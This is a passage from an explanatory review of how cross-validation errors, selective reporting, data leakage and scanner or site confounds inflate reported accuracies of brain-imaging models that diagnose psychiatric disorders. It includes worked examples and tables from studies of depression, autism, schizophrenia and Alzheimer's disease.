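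Many papers compute their error bars from the spread of accuracies across the folds. This treats the folds as separate studies, but they all come from the same participants, so their spread can't show how the result would have changed with a different hundred people. In Varoquaux's simulations, such error bars were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. A paper might therefore report plus or minus 7 points when the real margin is 10.

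Repeating cross-validation with new random splits produces more accuracy scores from the same people. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues showed that this can make equally good classifiers appear to differ. They built pairs of classifiers that were equally good by construction. For each pair, they trained one model, then added a random set of numbers to its weights to make one classifier and subtracted the same numbers to make the other. A common statistical test should rarely find a significant difference between the two. On scans from a large study of adolescents, going from one round of cross-validation to ten raised the share of comparisons that showed a significant difference by an average of 49 percentage points. A corrected version of the test reduced the problem but did not remove it.

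### Reporting the best of several results

Selective reporting of results biases published accuracies upward. Sampling error alone would not, because it is as likely to lower an accuracy as to raise it.

If ten research groups each test a model with a true accuracy of 61% on their own participants, and only the highest result is published, the published accuracy will on average be too high, even if no group makes a mistake. For a bell curve, the largest of ten independent draws is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. With 20 test participants per group, the standard error is 10.9 percentage points, so the expected published accuracy is about 61 + 1.54 × 10.9 = 78%. With 100 participants it is about 69%, and with 1,000 about 63%.

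A single team can produce the same effect by trying many pipelines. Varoquaux showed this with functional MRI data from one person who looked at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every other scanning session, so no method should have beaten 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard pipelines that differed in classifier, number of voxels and amount of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest accuracy was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

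Pipelines tested on the same data tend to make the same errors, so the best of 50 pipelines is usually less inflated than the best of 50 independent studies would be. But trying another pipeline takes an afternoon, and readers seldom learn how many a team tried. (Choosing a pipeline by its test score is also a form of leakage.)

The same problem affects claims that a new method beats an old one. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 126 classification papers from a leading medical-imaging conference. Among those with a separate test set, the median size was 500 images, and the best method typically beat the runner-up by one percentage point of accuracy. They estimated that in 86% of the papers, there was more than a 5% probability that the top method was no better than the runner-up. In 58%, that probability was above 30%. To establish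 a one-point lead, a team would need at least eight times the usual number of test images, or about 4,000. These probabilities depend on how often two methods get the same cases right. Papers rarely report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data, and their conclusion held across a range of plausible values. Psychiatric studies with 100 participants can rank methods much less reliably.

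### Accuracy and sample size across studies

If journals and researchers select for high accuracies, small studies should report higher figures than large ones, because their results vary more. Most surveys of the literature find this. Flint and colleagues cite an analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu in which the correlation between sample size and balanced accuracy was −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for ADHD. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* reports −0.41 for established schizophrenia and, with one outlying study excluded, −0.59 for first-episode psychosis.

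The evidence is weaker for some disorders than this list suggests. Kambeitz, Cabral and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Reply to: Sample Size, Model Robustness, and Classification Accuracy* that the correlation for depression was not statistically significant. Their own meta-analysis of depression studies had found no significant effect of sample size, although it did find effects of age and type of scan. Among deep-learning studies, Quaak and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 for all disorders together, but 0.02 for schizophrenia alone. Each of these analyses covers a limited number of studies, few of them large, so the correlation for any one disorder is itself estimated from a small sample of studies.

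### The argument that small studies have easier patients

Besides selection, differences in recruitment could also explain the pattern. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, noted that the best accuracies for schizophrenia were about 90% in small studies and fell below 70% in studies with more than 150 people per group. They argued that small studies recruit more uniform patients. A team that needs 30 patients can insist on a narrow age range and a short illness and find them all near one hospital, while a team that needs 300 has to relax its criteria. If different kinds of patients have different brain abnormalities, a model for the mixed group can use only the abnormalities they share. On this view, the accuracies in small studies are correct for their own patients, and the models fail elsewhere because other patients differ.

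Schnack and Kahn calculated how mixing different kinds of patients affects accuracy. Let *d* be the difference between the average model scores of patients and controls, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, the accuracy is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A uniform sample with *d* = 2 gives an accuracy of 84%. If there are two kinds of patients who share a fraction *f* of the useful brain features, *d* is multiplied by √((1 + *f*)/2) when the model is trained and tested on the mixture, and by *f* when it is trained on one kind and tested on the other. With *f* = 0.5, the accuracy falls to 81% in the first case and 69% in the second.

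Mixing two kinds of patients that overlap by half therefore lowers accuracy by only about three points. To reproduce the steep fall in the schizophrenia literature, Schnack and Kahn had to assume that the number of subgroups grows with the sample and that the subgroups share no useful features. They describe the resulting curve as an illustration, not a rigorous fit, and accept that chance and unpublished failures also contribute to the fall.

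Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022) also found evidence that uniformity matters, in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*. They ranked participants in two datasets, one a subset of ABIDE, by a score combining age, sex and scanning site, and used it to form more and less diverse groups. Diversity substantially affected how well the models predicted diagnoses in new people, even after careful matching and statistical correction. However, their score does not include the subtypes of illness central to Schnack and Kahn's argument.

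Flint and colleagues drew their groups at random, so their experiment shows that small samples can produce very high accuracies without being unusually uniform. It doesn't show that published small studies were random draws. To test that, one would want a set of ordinary single-hospital studies that all used the same method and all reported their results, good or bad.

*Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders* reports separate models for 13 sites, with accuracies from 45% to 81%. If the teams had published independently, the site with 81% would probably have attracted the most attention. Combined, the site results had a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 59%, which is no better than chance. If patients at a single hospital were much easier to classify, the typical site should have done better than the pooled data, which gave 65% accuracy. This is good evidence that the high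 site accuracies arose by chance, but each site's model had fewer people to learn from. Most sites also accepted patients with other psychiatric conditions, so these were not the strictly selected groups that Schnack and Kahn had in mind.

*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* describes a more direct attempt to find patients who are easier to classify. The researchers split a large depression sample by sex, age at first episode, number of episodes and use of antidepressants. After they corrected for differences between sites, balanced accuracy stayed between 48% and 55% in every subgroup. Among individual sites, the larger ones scored 50% to 55%, while scores at the smaller ones varied more widely, as expected from sampling error. These subgroups are still broad, and the correction may have removed some real signs of illness. A narrower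 subtype of depression could be easier to recognise, but nobody has found one by dividing patients in these ways.

A better test would be to take a model from a small study with strict entry criteria and try it on several hundred new people who meet the same criteria. Its accuracy should drop if the first result was luck, but hold steady if the patients really were easier to classify. The usual external validation can't distinguish these explanations because it uses a different mix of patients, so accuracy should drop in either case. Researchers could also compare a narrow and a broad patient group of equal size within one large dataset. With 200 test participants in each group, a true difference between 70% and 60% accuracy would be about twice its standard error, so the comparison is feasible with existing datasets.

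For depression, the evidence so far suggests that chance and selection mostly explain the high accuracies in very small studies. But among the 1,000 groups of 100 people that Flint and colleagues drew, the best accuracy was 81%. A study of that size that reports more than 90% is very unlikely to have done so by chance if the true accuracy is near 61%. Either its patients and controls were easier to tell apart, because of the illness or something else, or information about the test participants had reached the model.

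## How information from test patients leaks into the model

When a study of 100 people reports more than 90% accuracy in diagnosing depression, one possible reason is leakage. Leakage occurs when information about the test participants reaches the model, or influences the choice of model, before the test. Researchers often cause it without noticing because the steps responsible look like ordinary data preparation. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles 22 reviews of errors in machine-learning research from 17 scientific fields. All 22 found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers.

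Leakage is harder to detect than overfitting or chance. Testing a model on data kept fully separate from its training reveals overfitting, and the effect of chance shrinks when the test set grows or other teams repeat the study. Leakage makes the test itself unreliable, usually by raising the score. A leaky study that tests 1,000 people instead of 100 gets narrower error bars around a wrong figure, and ten teams that make the same mistake will seem to confirm each other's results.

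Overfitting also makes some kinds of leakage worse, because a network that has memorised its training participants can label them correctly if they reappear in the test set.

### The same person in the training and test sets

Some researchers cut each 3D scan into flat slices and train a 2D network, of the kind used for photographs, on the slices. A study of 100 people with 50 slices each then has 5,000 images. If a random 80% of them go into the training set and the rest into the test set, the chance that all 50 slices from one person go into the training set is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Practically everyone therefore appears in both sets, often with neighbouring slices that look almost identical. The network can label a test slice by matching it to the same person's training slices, without using any sign of illness.

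The best measurements of this effect in MRI come from studies of Alzheimer's disease, which is neurological rather than psychiatric, but the mistake works the same way for any diagnosis. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) trained 2D networks on the same scans, split in two different ways. One method kept all of a person's slices on the same side of the split, and the other assigned slices at random. The table shows the results for one of their three networks.

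| Labels to predict | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 200 | 66% | 94% |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy, small samples | 34 | 54% | 99% |
| Random labels | 200 | 53% | 96% |
| Newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease or healthy | 200 | 48% | 94% |
| Newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease or healthy, one local dataset | 34 | 54% | 96% |

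With random labels there was no illness to detect, yet the network still reached 96% accuracy. In the smaller Alzheimer's samples, accuracy was lower than in the larger one when the data were split by person but higher when they were split by slice, perhaps because 34 people are easier to tell apart than 200. Yagis and colleagues say that their networks were badly overfitted, and that better training might have narrowed the gap by raising accuracy on the split by person. They also cite a study of 666 people in which balanced accuracy rose from 79% to 100% when the researchers split by slice.

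*Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a failed attempt to reproduce published accuracies of nearly 100% from functional MRI. The team came closer to those figures only when they let slices from the same person appear in both the training and test sets, and even then the median accuracy was 84%.

A 3D network that processes whole scans avoids the problem with slices, but the same leak can occur if a participant had several scans. It can also occur if a team augments the data before splitting it, by making shifted or mirrored copies of each scan, because the test set will then contain near-duplicates of training scans.

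*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies. Accuracy averaged 78.5% in the 27 studies with a low risk of leakage, 91.3% in the 11 whose descriptions were ambiguous, and 97.1% in the six with clear or probable leakage. The studies also differed in their data and methods, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. Only two of the 44 met the review's three criteria by splitting data by person, testing on an independent dataset, and controlling for confounds such as age and scanner.

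The review reports that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the earlier period contains only three studies. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, found that about 31% of studies used slices or smaller patches of scans. Few of the studies that applied convolutional networks to these slices or patches reported splitting the data by person.

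In psychiatry, the clearest evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example. If they split the data by segment, the same person can end up in both the training and test sets. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) found that the same network scored 99.8% on an Alzheimer's dataset when they split it by segment and 53.0% when they split it by person. Of the 63 published deep-learning studies they checked, only 17 had clearly avoided this leakage, including eight of the 25 on ADHD, depression or schizophrenia.

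In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) examined 95 papers containing 119 evaluations. They found leakage in 74 evaluations and none in 25, and could not judge the other 20. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. Six of the papers had tried both ways of splitting the same data, and their average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when they split it by person.

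Racz and Csukly also ran their own tests on three public datasets. On the smallest, with 14 patients and 14 controls, a pretrained convolutional network's score dropped from 86% to 58% when they split the data by person. The score of a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of EEG recordings dropped from 98% to 73%, so pretraining did not prevent the inflation. The drop was smaller on a dataset of adolescents, where the convolutional network lost four points. In all three datasets, segments from one person resembled each other more than they resembled segments from other people with the same diagnosis.

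Even the 86% is probably too high. None of the 95 papers reported training on one dataset and testing on another, and 43 of them used the same 28-person dataset. In Racz and Csukly's own tests without leakage, accuracies ranged from 56% to 83%, although they did not tune their models for the highest accuracy.

### Selecting features before splitting the data

With thousands of measurements per person, researchers often keep only those that differ most between patients and controls. If they select these measurements using the whole dataset, the test participants' diagnoses influence which measurements the model uses.

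Suppose a study has 50 patients and 50 controls, and each person's 6,670 correlations between brain regions are independent random noise. For any one correlation, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations. The 20 largest differences will average about 0.65 in size. If the team adds up those 20 correlations, with the signs set so that patients score higher, the groups will differ by √20 × 0.65 = 2.9 standard deviations of the total. The formula from the previous section then gives an accuracy of Φ(2.9/2), or about 93%. The model would be right half the time on new people, but cross-validation will not catch the error, because the team picked the 20 correlations using everyone's data, including data from the test people in each fold.

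In 2017, Marcel Just and colleagues reported that, using data from a few dozen participants, they could identify young people with suicidal thoughts from functional MRI with 91% accuracy. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), the psychologist Timothy Verstynen noticed that the held-out participants might have influenced the choice of features, and he could not reproduce the result. He and Konrad Kording submitted a critique in 2020. The original team retracted the paper in April 2023, acknowledging that the features had been "tuned to that particular dataset".

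Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, compared leakage from feature selection with other kinds of leakage. They used functional connectivity from four datasets of children and young adults to predict attention problems, scores on a reasoning test, and age. Their main measure was the correlation between predicted and actual values. The table gives the correlation without leakage in a dataset of 424 to 605 people and the change each mistake produced.

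| Mistake | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Selecting features on everyone | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20% of the participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Putting relatives on both sides of the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fitting the site correction on everyone | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Removing the effects of variables such as age and sex using everyone | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

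Feature selection and duplicated participants inflated measured performance the most, and the inflation was greatest where the real signal was weakest. The model could not predict attention problems at all without leakage, but appeared moderately successful with it. This is worrying for psychiatric diagnosis, where the signal is also weak. Leakage can also make models look worse than they are, as the last mistake in the table did.

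Relatives mattered little in these datasets because most participants had no family members in the study. In a sample of only twins, the correlations rose by 0.02 to 0.04. Feature selection distorted the results least in the largest dataset, which had nearly 8,000 children, probably because with that many children it picks much the same features whichever ones are included. With only 100 people the effects were erratic, and in one analysis, splitting relatives between the training and test data changed the correlation by anything from −0.34 to +0.25. Rosenblatt and colleagues used fairly simple models, and they expect leakage to affect neural networks more because such networks can memorise data.

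How much the leak inflates accuracy also depends on how strict the selection is. When Racz and Csukly kept half of about 400 EEG features, choosing them on the full dataset made a negligible difference. When they kept only ten, doing so raised accuracy by an average of 8.7 points. The two tests used different classifiers, but this pattern is expected from the noise calculation above, since a stricter selection keeps only the features that look most predictive by chance. The mistake is still common. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that researchers frequently selected features before splitting the data, in a literature where most studies had fewer than 100 participants.

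### Choosing the checkpoint on the test set

During training, the software can save a copy of the network's weights, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data, and the team then chooses which checkpoint to keep. If they choose the one with the highest test accuracy, they have used the test set as a validation set and no longer have a separate test set.

Suppose the network's true accuracy is 60% at every checkpoint and the test set has 40 people, which gives a standard error of 7.7 percentage points. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same errors, so 50 of them might vary no more than ten independent models would. By the calculation in the previous section, the best of ten would on average have a reported accuracy of about 72%.

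*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) describes studies that use the same held-out group to decide when to stop training and to report the result. Nested cross-validation avoids this, but in a small study it leaves fewer people for training, which may be why some teams skip it.

### Fitting the site correction on everyone

Measurements from different scanners are not directly comparable, so teams that pool data from several hospitals often adjust each measurement to have a similar average and spread at every site. ComBat is a widely used method for this. If a team fits ComBat on the whole dataset, the test scans affect how it adjusts the training scans. As the table above shows, this did almost no harm in the datasets that Rosenblatt and colleagues used.

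Correcting for differences between hospitals can do much more harm when one hospital contributes mostly patients and another mostly controls, because making their scans look alike would erase much of the difference between ill and healthy people. To prevent this, researchers often give ComBat the diagnoses so that it preserves their effect. But ComBat then needs a test person's diagnosis to correct that person's scan.

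A small example shows how the diagnosis gets into the corrected scan. Suppose controls average 100 on some measurement, patients average 96, and one scanner doubles individual differences. ComBat will halve each person's distance from their group's average. If a control and a patient at that site both have a value of 98, the control's corrected value is 100 − 2/2 = 99 and the patient's is 96 + 2/2 = 97. The corrected values differ only because of the diagnosis label.

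Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, tested this by predicting age from the scans of healthy people. They first took 200 scans from each of four sites, with a different age range at each site. The average error was 6.2 years without correction, and 3.8 and 4.3 years with two leaky versions of the correction. A version that did not use the ages removed the signal altogether, and the error rose to 15.9 years. When every site covered the same age range, every version had an error between 6.0 and 6.3 years, so the correction gave no real benefit and the leak did little harm.

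Nieto and colleagues propose a method that corrects each test scan several times, once for each possible label. A second model then combines the resulting predictions. On the uneven sites, the method had an error of 4.1 years without using any test person's age. In such data, the site alone reveals a lot about a person's age, so this result does not show that the model can predict age that accurately from the brain.

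### Inputs that contain the label

Sometimes a model's inputs reveal the diagnosis it is supposed to predict. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that predicted high blood pressure using data on whether people took drugs for it.

Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, found a purer case in two public datasets of autism questionnaires. Each record consists of ten answers and a label. The label was positive exactly when the answers added up to at least four in all 1,054 toddler records, and at least seven in all 704 adult records. A model can therefore predict the label just by adding up the answers, which is how Ubaida and colleagues explain the published accuracies of 95% to 100% on these datasets.

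### An audit of an autism pipeline

The two questionnaires were part of a pipeline with a reported balanced accuracy of 0.999. It combined them with a graph network that looked for autism in functional connectivity. Ubaida and colleagues read the code and found five leaks:

- The questionnaire labels were sums of the questionnaire answers.
- The code kept the checkpoint that did best on the held-out site.
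- It fitted the formula for combining the models' outputs on the same people it used to score that formula.
- It drew some of the probabilities at random around the true label, instead of taking them from a model.
- It fitted the site correction on all sites, including the held-out one.

They rebuilt the analysis with scans of 871 people, 403 of whom had an autism diagnosis, from 17 ABIDE sites. In each round they held out one site and used it only for the final test. They then removed the leaks in stages.

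| Stage | Balanced accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 0.999 | |
| Remove the questionnaires | 0.637 | −0.362 |
| Use real model outputs, and stop choosing checkpoints on the held-out site | 0.557 | −0.080 |
| Refit the combining formula without the held-out site, and report the best system instead of the graph network | 0.646 | +0.089 |
| Fit the site correction on the training sites only | 0.632 | −0.013 |

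Nearly all of the apparent success came from the questionnaires. The effects of the other leaks are less clear, because the second stage fixed two leaks at once and the rise in the third stage came from switching to a better system. In a separate comparison, fitting the combining formula on the same people it scored raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.697.

Using the held-out site's own scans in the site correction raised the AUC by 0.024 for the combined system and 0.031 for one of the simpler models, but made no difference to the graph network. Ubaida and colleagues note that this is standard practice and involves no diagnoses, so whether to call it leakage depends on the intended use. The correction might legitimately benefit a hospital that could supply a batch of scans in advance, but not one that wanted a result for its first patient. The gain is about as large as many of the differences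 between network designs that papers present as progress.

Without leakage, the graph network had an AUC of 0.648. A kernel machine (a support vector machine with a curved boundary) had an AUC of 0.679, even though it received only about the strongest quarter of the connections. The kernel machine also labelled significantly more people correctly. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC ran from −0.002 to 0.065, so the audit gives good evidence that the graph network was no better than the kernel machine, but weaker evidence that it was worse.

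Ubaida and colleagues also trained a graph network on half of the participants and tested whether its output probabilities could be used to tell who was in that half. This attack scored 0.710, where 0.5 is chance. On the other half, the network detected autism with an AUC of only 0.610. Its outputs were therefore a better guide to who was in the training data than to who had autism, which helps explain why including the same person in both the training and test sets is so damaging.

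The audit also trained the models on 14 sites and tested them once on the other three, with 359 people. The kernel machine reached 0.738 and the graph network 0.706. This test is not fully independent, because the three sites belong to the same ABIDE release and had been easier than average in the main analysis. The audit covers only one pipeline, with an extreme result, and a typical study's score may fall less when leakage is removed.

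### Leaked results in meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, which reduces the effect of chance but not of any bias they share. van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, re-examined a meta-analysis on predicting whether treatment for depression would work. They found signs of leakage in at least 20 of the MRI studies (45%) and five of the studies that used clinical information (38%). The typical mistake was to pick variables that differed significantly between people who did and did not respond to treatment, then test a model using those variables on the same people.

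The meta-analysis measured performance with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is

sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity).

It reported the natural logarithm of this ratio. After van de Mortel and van Wingen excluded the suspect studies, the average fell from 2.53 to 2.02 for MRI and from 1.62 to 1.32 for clinical information. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, balanced accuracy fell from about 78% to 73% for MRI and from 69% to 66% for clinical information. MRI still performed better than clinical information, but the p-value was 0.04 and results varied much more across studies. Many of the remaining MRI studies also used leave-one-out cross-validation in small samples, so the corrected figures may still be too high.

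### What to check in a methods section

Readers can spot signs of several of these mistakes in the published paper. If a paper describes a test set of 4,000 images from a study of 200 people, it should state that the researchers split the data by person. It should state the same for follow-up scans and augmented copies. If a paper describes choosing brain regions that differed significantly between the groups before it mentions training and test sets, the choice may have used test patients' data. The paper should also state which participants' data the researchers used to choose the stopping point and other settings, and those participants should not be included in the reported accuracy.

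In a study with several sites, readers can check whether the team refitted the site correction within each fold and whether the correction used the diagnoses. A table of the numbers of patients and controls at each site shows how much this could matter. For questionnaires and clinical scores, Ubaida and colleagues suggest checking whether one could calculate the label by hand from the inputs.

*Beyond Anatomy* (2026) reports 95.0% accuracy for a combination of five graph networks on 400 people from ABIDE, where results of 65% to 70% are typical. It also discloses that this figure comes from a single test group of 60 people, and that its findings are exploratory because of unresolved questions about a site correction involving the diagnoses.

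Many papers lack the detail needed for these checks. In 22 of the 95 schizophrenia papers, Racz and Csukly could not tell how the researchers had split the data or selected features, and only three papers gave access to their code. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish answers to 21 questions about possible leaks. This would help, but a team can describe a sound procedure and still make a mistake in the code.

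A stronger safeguard is to have someone else keep the test data. In the 2018 depression competition, where no team exceeded 65%, entrants could not tune their models on the people held back for testing. Ubaida and colleagues describe a similar challenge for autism, in which the best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80 on the hidden test set. The AUC fell to 0.72 on scans from another site, which the organisers added after the challenge closed.

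## Scanners, hospitals and other differences mistaken for illness

A hidden test set prevents most leakage, but a model can still score well on it for reasons unrelated to illness. If a study scanned most of its patients on one machine and most of its controls on another, a model can do well just by recognising the machine. Such a difference is a confound, meaning that it predicts the diagnosis within the study and leaves some trace in the scan but isn't part of the illness.

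Suppose a study has 100 patients and 100 controls. Scanner A was used for 80 of the patients and 20 of the controls, and scanner B for everyone else. A model that detects only which scanner was used, and labels everyone from scanner A a patient, classifies 80 patients and 80 controls correctly. Its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all 80%.

Cross-validation won't reveal the problem, even without leakage. Splitting the participants at random gives the training and test groups about the same mix of scanners and diagnoses, so the shortcut works equally well in both and, as with leakage, a larger study would not help.

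A model that uses the scanner as a shortcut to the diagnosis fails when the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis. If the model labels everyone from scanner A a patient, its sensitivity within that group is 100%, its specificity is 0% and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Researchers can therefore look for this confound by calculating balanced accuracy separately for each scanner, if each one has enough patients and controls.

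### Differences that a model can read from a scan

Networks are good at recognising where a scan comes from. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, used 1,880 structural scans that 41 sites had collected for research on Parkinson's disease. They trained a version of the 3D network by Peng and colleagues to identify the site, and it was right 85% of the time. Matching the brightness of every scan to a reference left the accuracy at 85%. They also tried maps that record only how much each part of a brain must expand or shrink to fit a template. These maps contain no brightness information, but the network still identified the right site 54% of the time. When the researchers randomly assigned people to ten made-up sites, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected by chance.

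Some of the network's success probably came from differences between the people recruited at each site rather than between the scanners. A diagnostic network could use either kind of difference. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, which describes the work of a group studying anxiety, warns that site and scanner can have larger effects than the diagnosis.

Head motion can be a confound even with a single scanner. It blurs structural scans and distorts the correlations between brain regions in functional ones. In the data for *Challenges in multi-task learning for fMRI-based diagnosis* (Harvey, Moreau and colleagues, 2024), patients with ADHD, autism, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder moved more on average than their controls. For schizophrenia, the average movement between successive brain volumes was 0.17 mm in patients and 0.14 mm in controls, a difference of about half a standard deviation.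 If movement follows a bell curve in both groups, a model using only movement would label roughly 60% of people correctly. For autism, where the averages were 0.17 and 0.16 mm, it would label about 54% correctly.

A model's output can be related to motion without being biased by it. If autistic participants move more, a model that truly detects autism will also tend to give higher scores to people who move more. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, designed a test that allows for this. It shuffles the motion values among participants while preserving their relationship with the diagnosis, then checks whether the model's outputs follow the real values more closely than the shuffled ones. The test found motion bias in a model trained on functional connectivity from 866 ABIDE participants, with people who moved more receiving higher autism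 scores. The model was also biased by site, which explained 17% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 13% for diagnosis.

Age and sex are also easy to read from a scan, as the UK Biobank studies described earlier showed. In the ADHD data that Harvey and colleagues used, 30% of the patients and 52% of the controls were female. A model that recognised only sex and labelled every male as having ADHD would have a balanced accuracy of 61% in that sample.

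Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), in *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, trained models to sort 973 people into controls and two types of ADHD. Personal characteristics could predict the diagnosis better than functional MRI did. Researchers who use scans for diagnosis should therefore show that their model beats one given only facts such as age and sex.

Unlike scanner or hospital, medication and length of illness follow from the diagnosis. Controls seldom take antipsychotics and have no history of the illness. A model that detected the effects of a drug could look excellent in a study of treated patients but fail at a first appointment, when many patients haven't started treatment.

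There is less direct evidence that models can detect medication use or illness duration from scans. In *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, balanced accuracy was 72% for patients taking antidepressants and 56% for those not taking them. It was 64% for patients with repeated episodes and 56% for those in their first. But these differences disappeared after correction for site, so they may have been largely due to differences between the hospitals that scanned the patients.

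### Matching and statistical correction

Researchers can remove a confound by matching, or selecting patients and controls who are alike in age, sex or scanner. The main drawback is that matching excludes participants. When Benkarim and colleagues matched autistic and non-autistic participants on age, sex and site, one of their datasets shrank from 208 people to 126. The remaining participants may also be less typical of the people a clinic sees. It is usually impossible to match treated patients and healthy controls for medication use.

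Regression adjusts for differences such as age without excluding any participants. Researchers estimate how much each brain measurement changes with age, for example, and subtract that effect from every person's value. The ENIGMA depression benchmark did this for age, sex and head size, using only healthy controls from the training data to estimate the effects so that depression would not distort them. This version assumes linear effects, but some brain volumes change with age along a curve.

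ComBat is a more elaborate correction for site. In a simplified form of the equation given by Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022) in *Site effects how-to and when*, it calculates

corrected value = (original value − expected value − site shift) / site spread + expected value.

ComBat predicts an expected value for each measurement from characteristics whose effects the researchers want to preserve, such as age and sex. It then estimates each site's shift, which is how far the site's measurements lie above or below the expected values, and its spread, which is how widely they vary compared with other sites. The estimates for each measurement are based partly on the site's other measurements, which makes them more stable for small sites.

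As Bayer and colleagues point out, ComBat preserves only the characteristics that researchers specify, so it can erase signs of illness if they leave out the diagnosis.

Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners and scan the same number of people. At both, a brain measurement averages 100 in controls and 90 in patients. Hospital A's participants are 80% patients, so its average is 92. Hospital B's are 20% patients, so its average is 98. A correction that gives both hospitals the overall average of 95 adds 3 to everyone at A and subtracts 3 from everyone at B. Across both hospitals, patients now average 91.8 and controls 98.2. The difference has shrunk from 10 to 6.4, although there was no scanner effect to remove. If A had only patients and B only controls, the correction would erase the difference.

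Specifying the diagnosis avoids this loss but can leak the labels of test patients (see the previous section). Bayer and colleagues also advise against ComBat when sites differ greatly in size, and note that it works best when people at different sites have similar characteristics.

ComBat can also leave some of the confound in the data. It adjusts the average and spread of each measurement but not the correlations between measurements, so a model that combines many of them may still detect site differences. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* proposes an extension that adjusts the correlations too. In Spisak's autism model, some site bias was still detectable after ComBat, though not after ordinary regression.

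Correction can raise accuracy. When Spisak corrected for site, the autism model's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 with either method. Site was only weakly related to diagnosis in these data, so site differences probably acted mostly as noise that made autism harder to detect. Correcting for motion lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.69 or 0.70.

Researchers can also measure scanner effects directly if they plan for it. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* scanned the same healthy volunteers at every site. Differences between one person's scans at two sites mostly reflect the equipment and procedures, not who the sites recruited. This mattered for the main dataset of 805 people from nine sites, because all 49 autistic participants came from one site. The method is expensive, and researchers can't use it on old collections unless the original scanners are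 still in service and unchanged.

### The ENIGMA depression benchmark

The depression benchmark is a good test of how much a site confound can contribute to accuracy. It used 152 measurements of cortical thickness, surface area and brain volume from 5,365 people in 30 cohorts, of whom 2,288 had depression. The researchers trained eight standard models, all simpler than a deep network. In one split of the data, they spread every cohort across the training and test groups, and in the other they kept each cohort whole, so that the models were always tested on unfamiliar cohorts. The table shows the range of balanced accuracy across the eight models.

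| Test | Without ComBat | With ComBat |
|---|---|---|
| Same cohorts in training and test groups | 61% to 64% | 51% to 53% |
| Whole cohorts held out | 50% to 53% | 51% to 52% |

The researchers had expected ComBat to improve the results. Instead, it removed nearly all of the models' apparent ability to detect depression.

The cohorts differed greatly in their share of patients. In the largest, 25% of the 1,229 participants had depression, while four cohorts had no controls. A model could therefore use a person's cohort to help predict their diagnosis. Based on the published cohort sizes, a model that used no brain data and labelled people as depressed whenever their cohort had an above-average share of patients would detect 66% of patients and correctly clear 68% of controls. Its balanced accuracy would be 67%, higher than any of the eight models achieved.

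ComBat might also have removed real signs of depression, as in the example of the two hospitals, and the researchers acknowledge this. But that removal can't explain why accuracy on held-out cohorts was low without ComBat. Accuracy might have been low there because real signs of depression are hard to recognise on an unfamiliar scanner.

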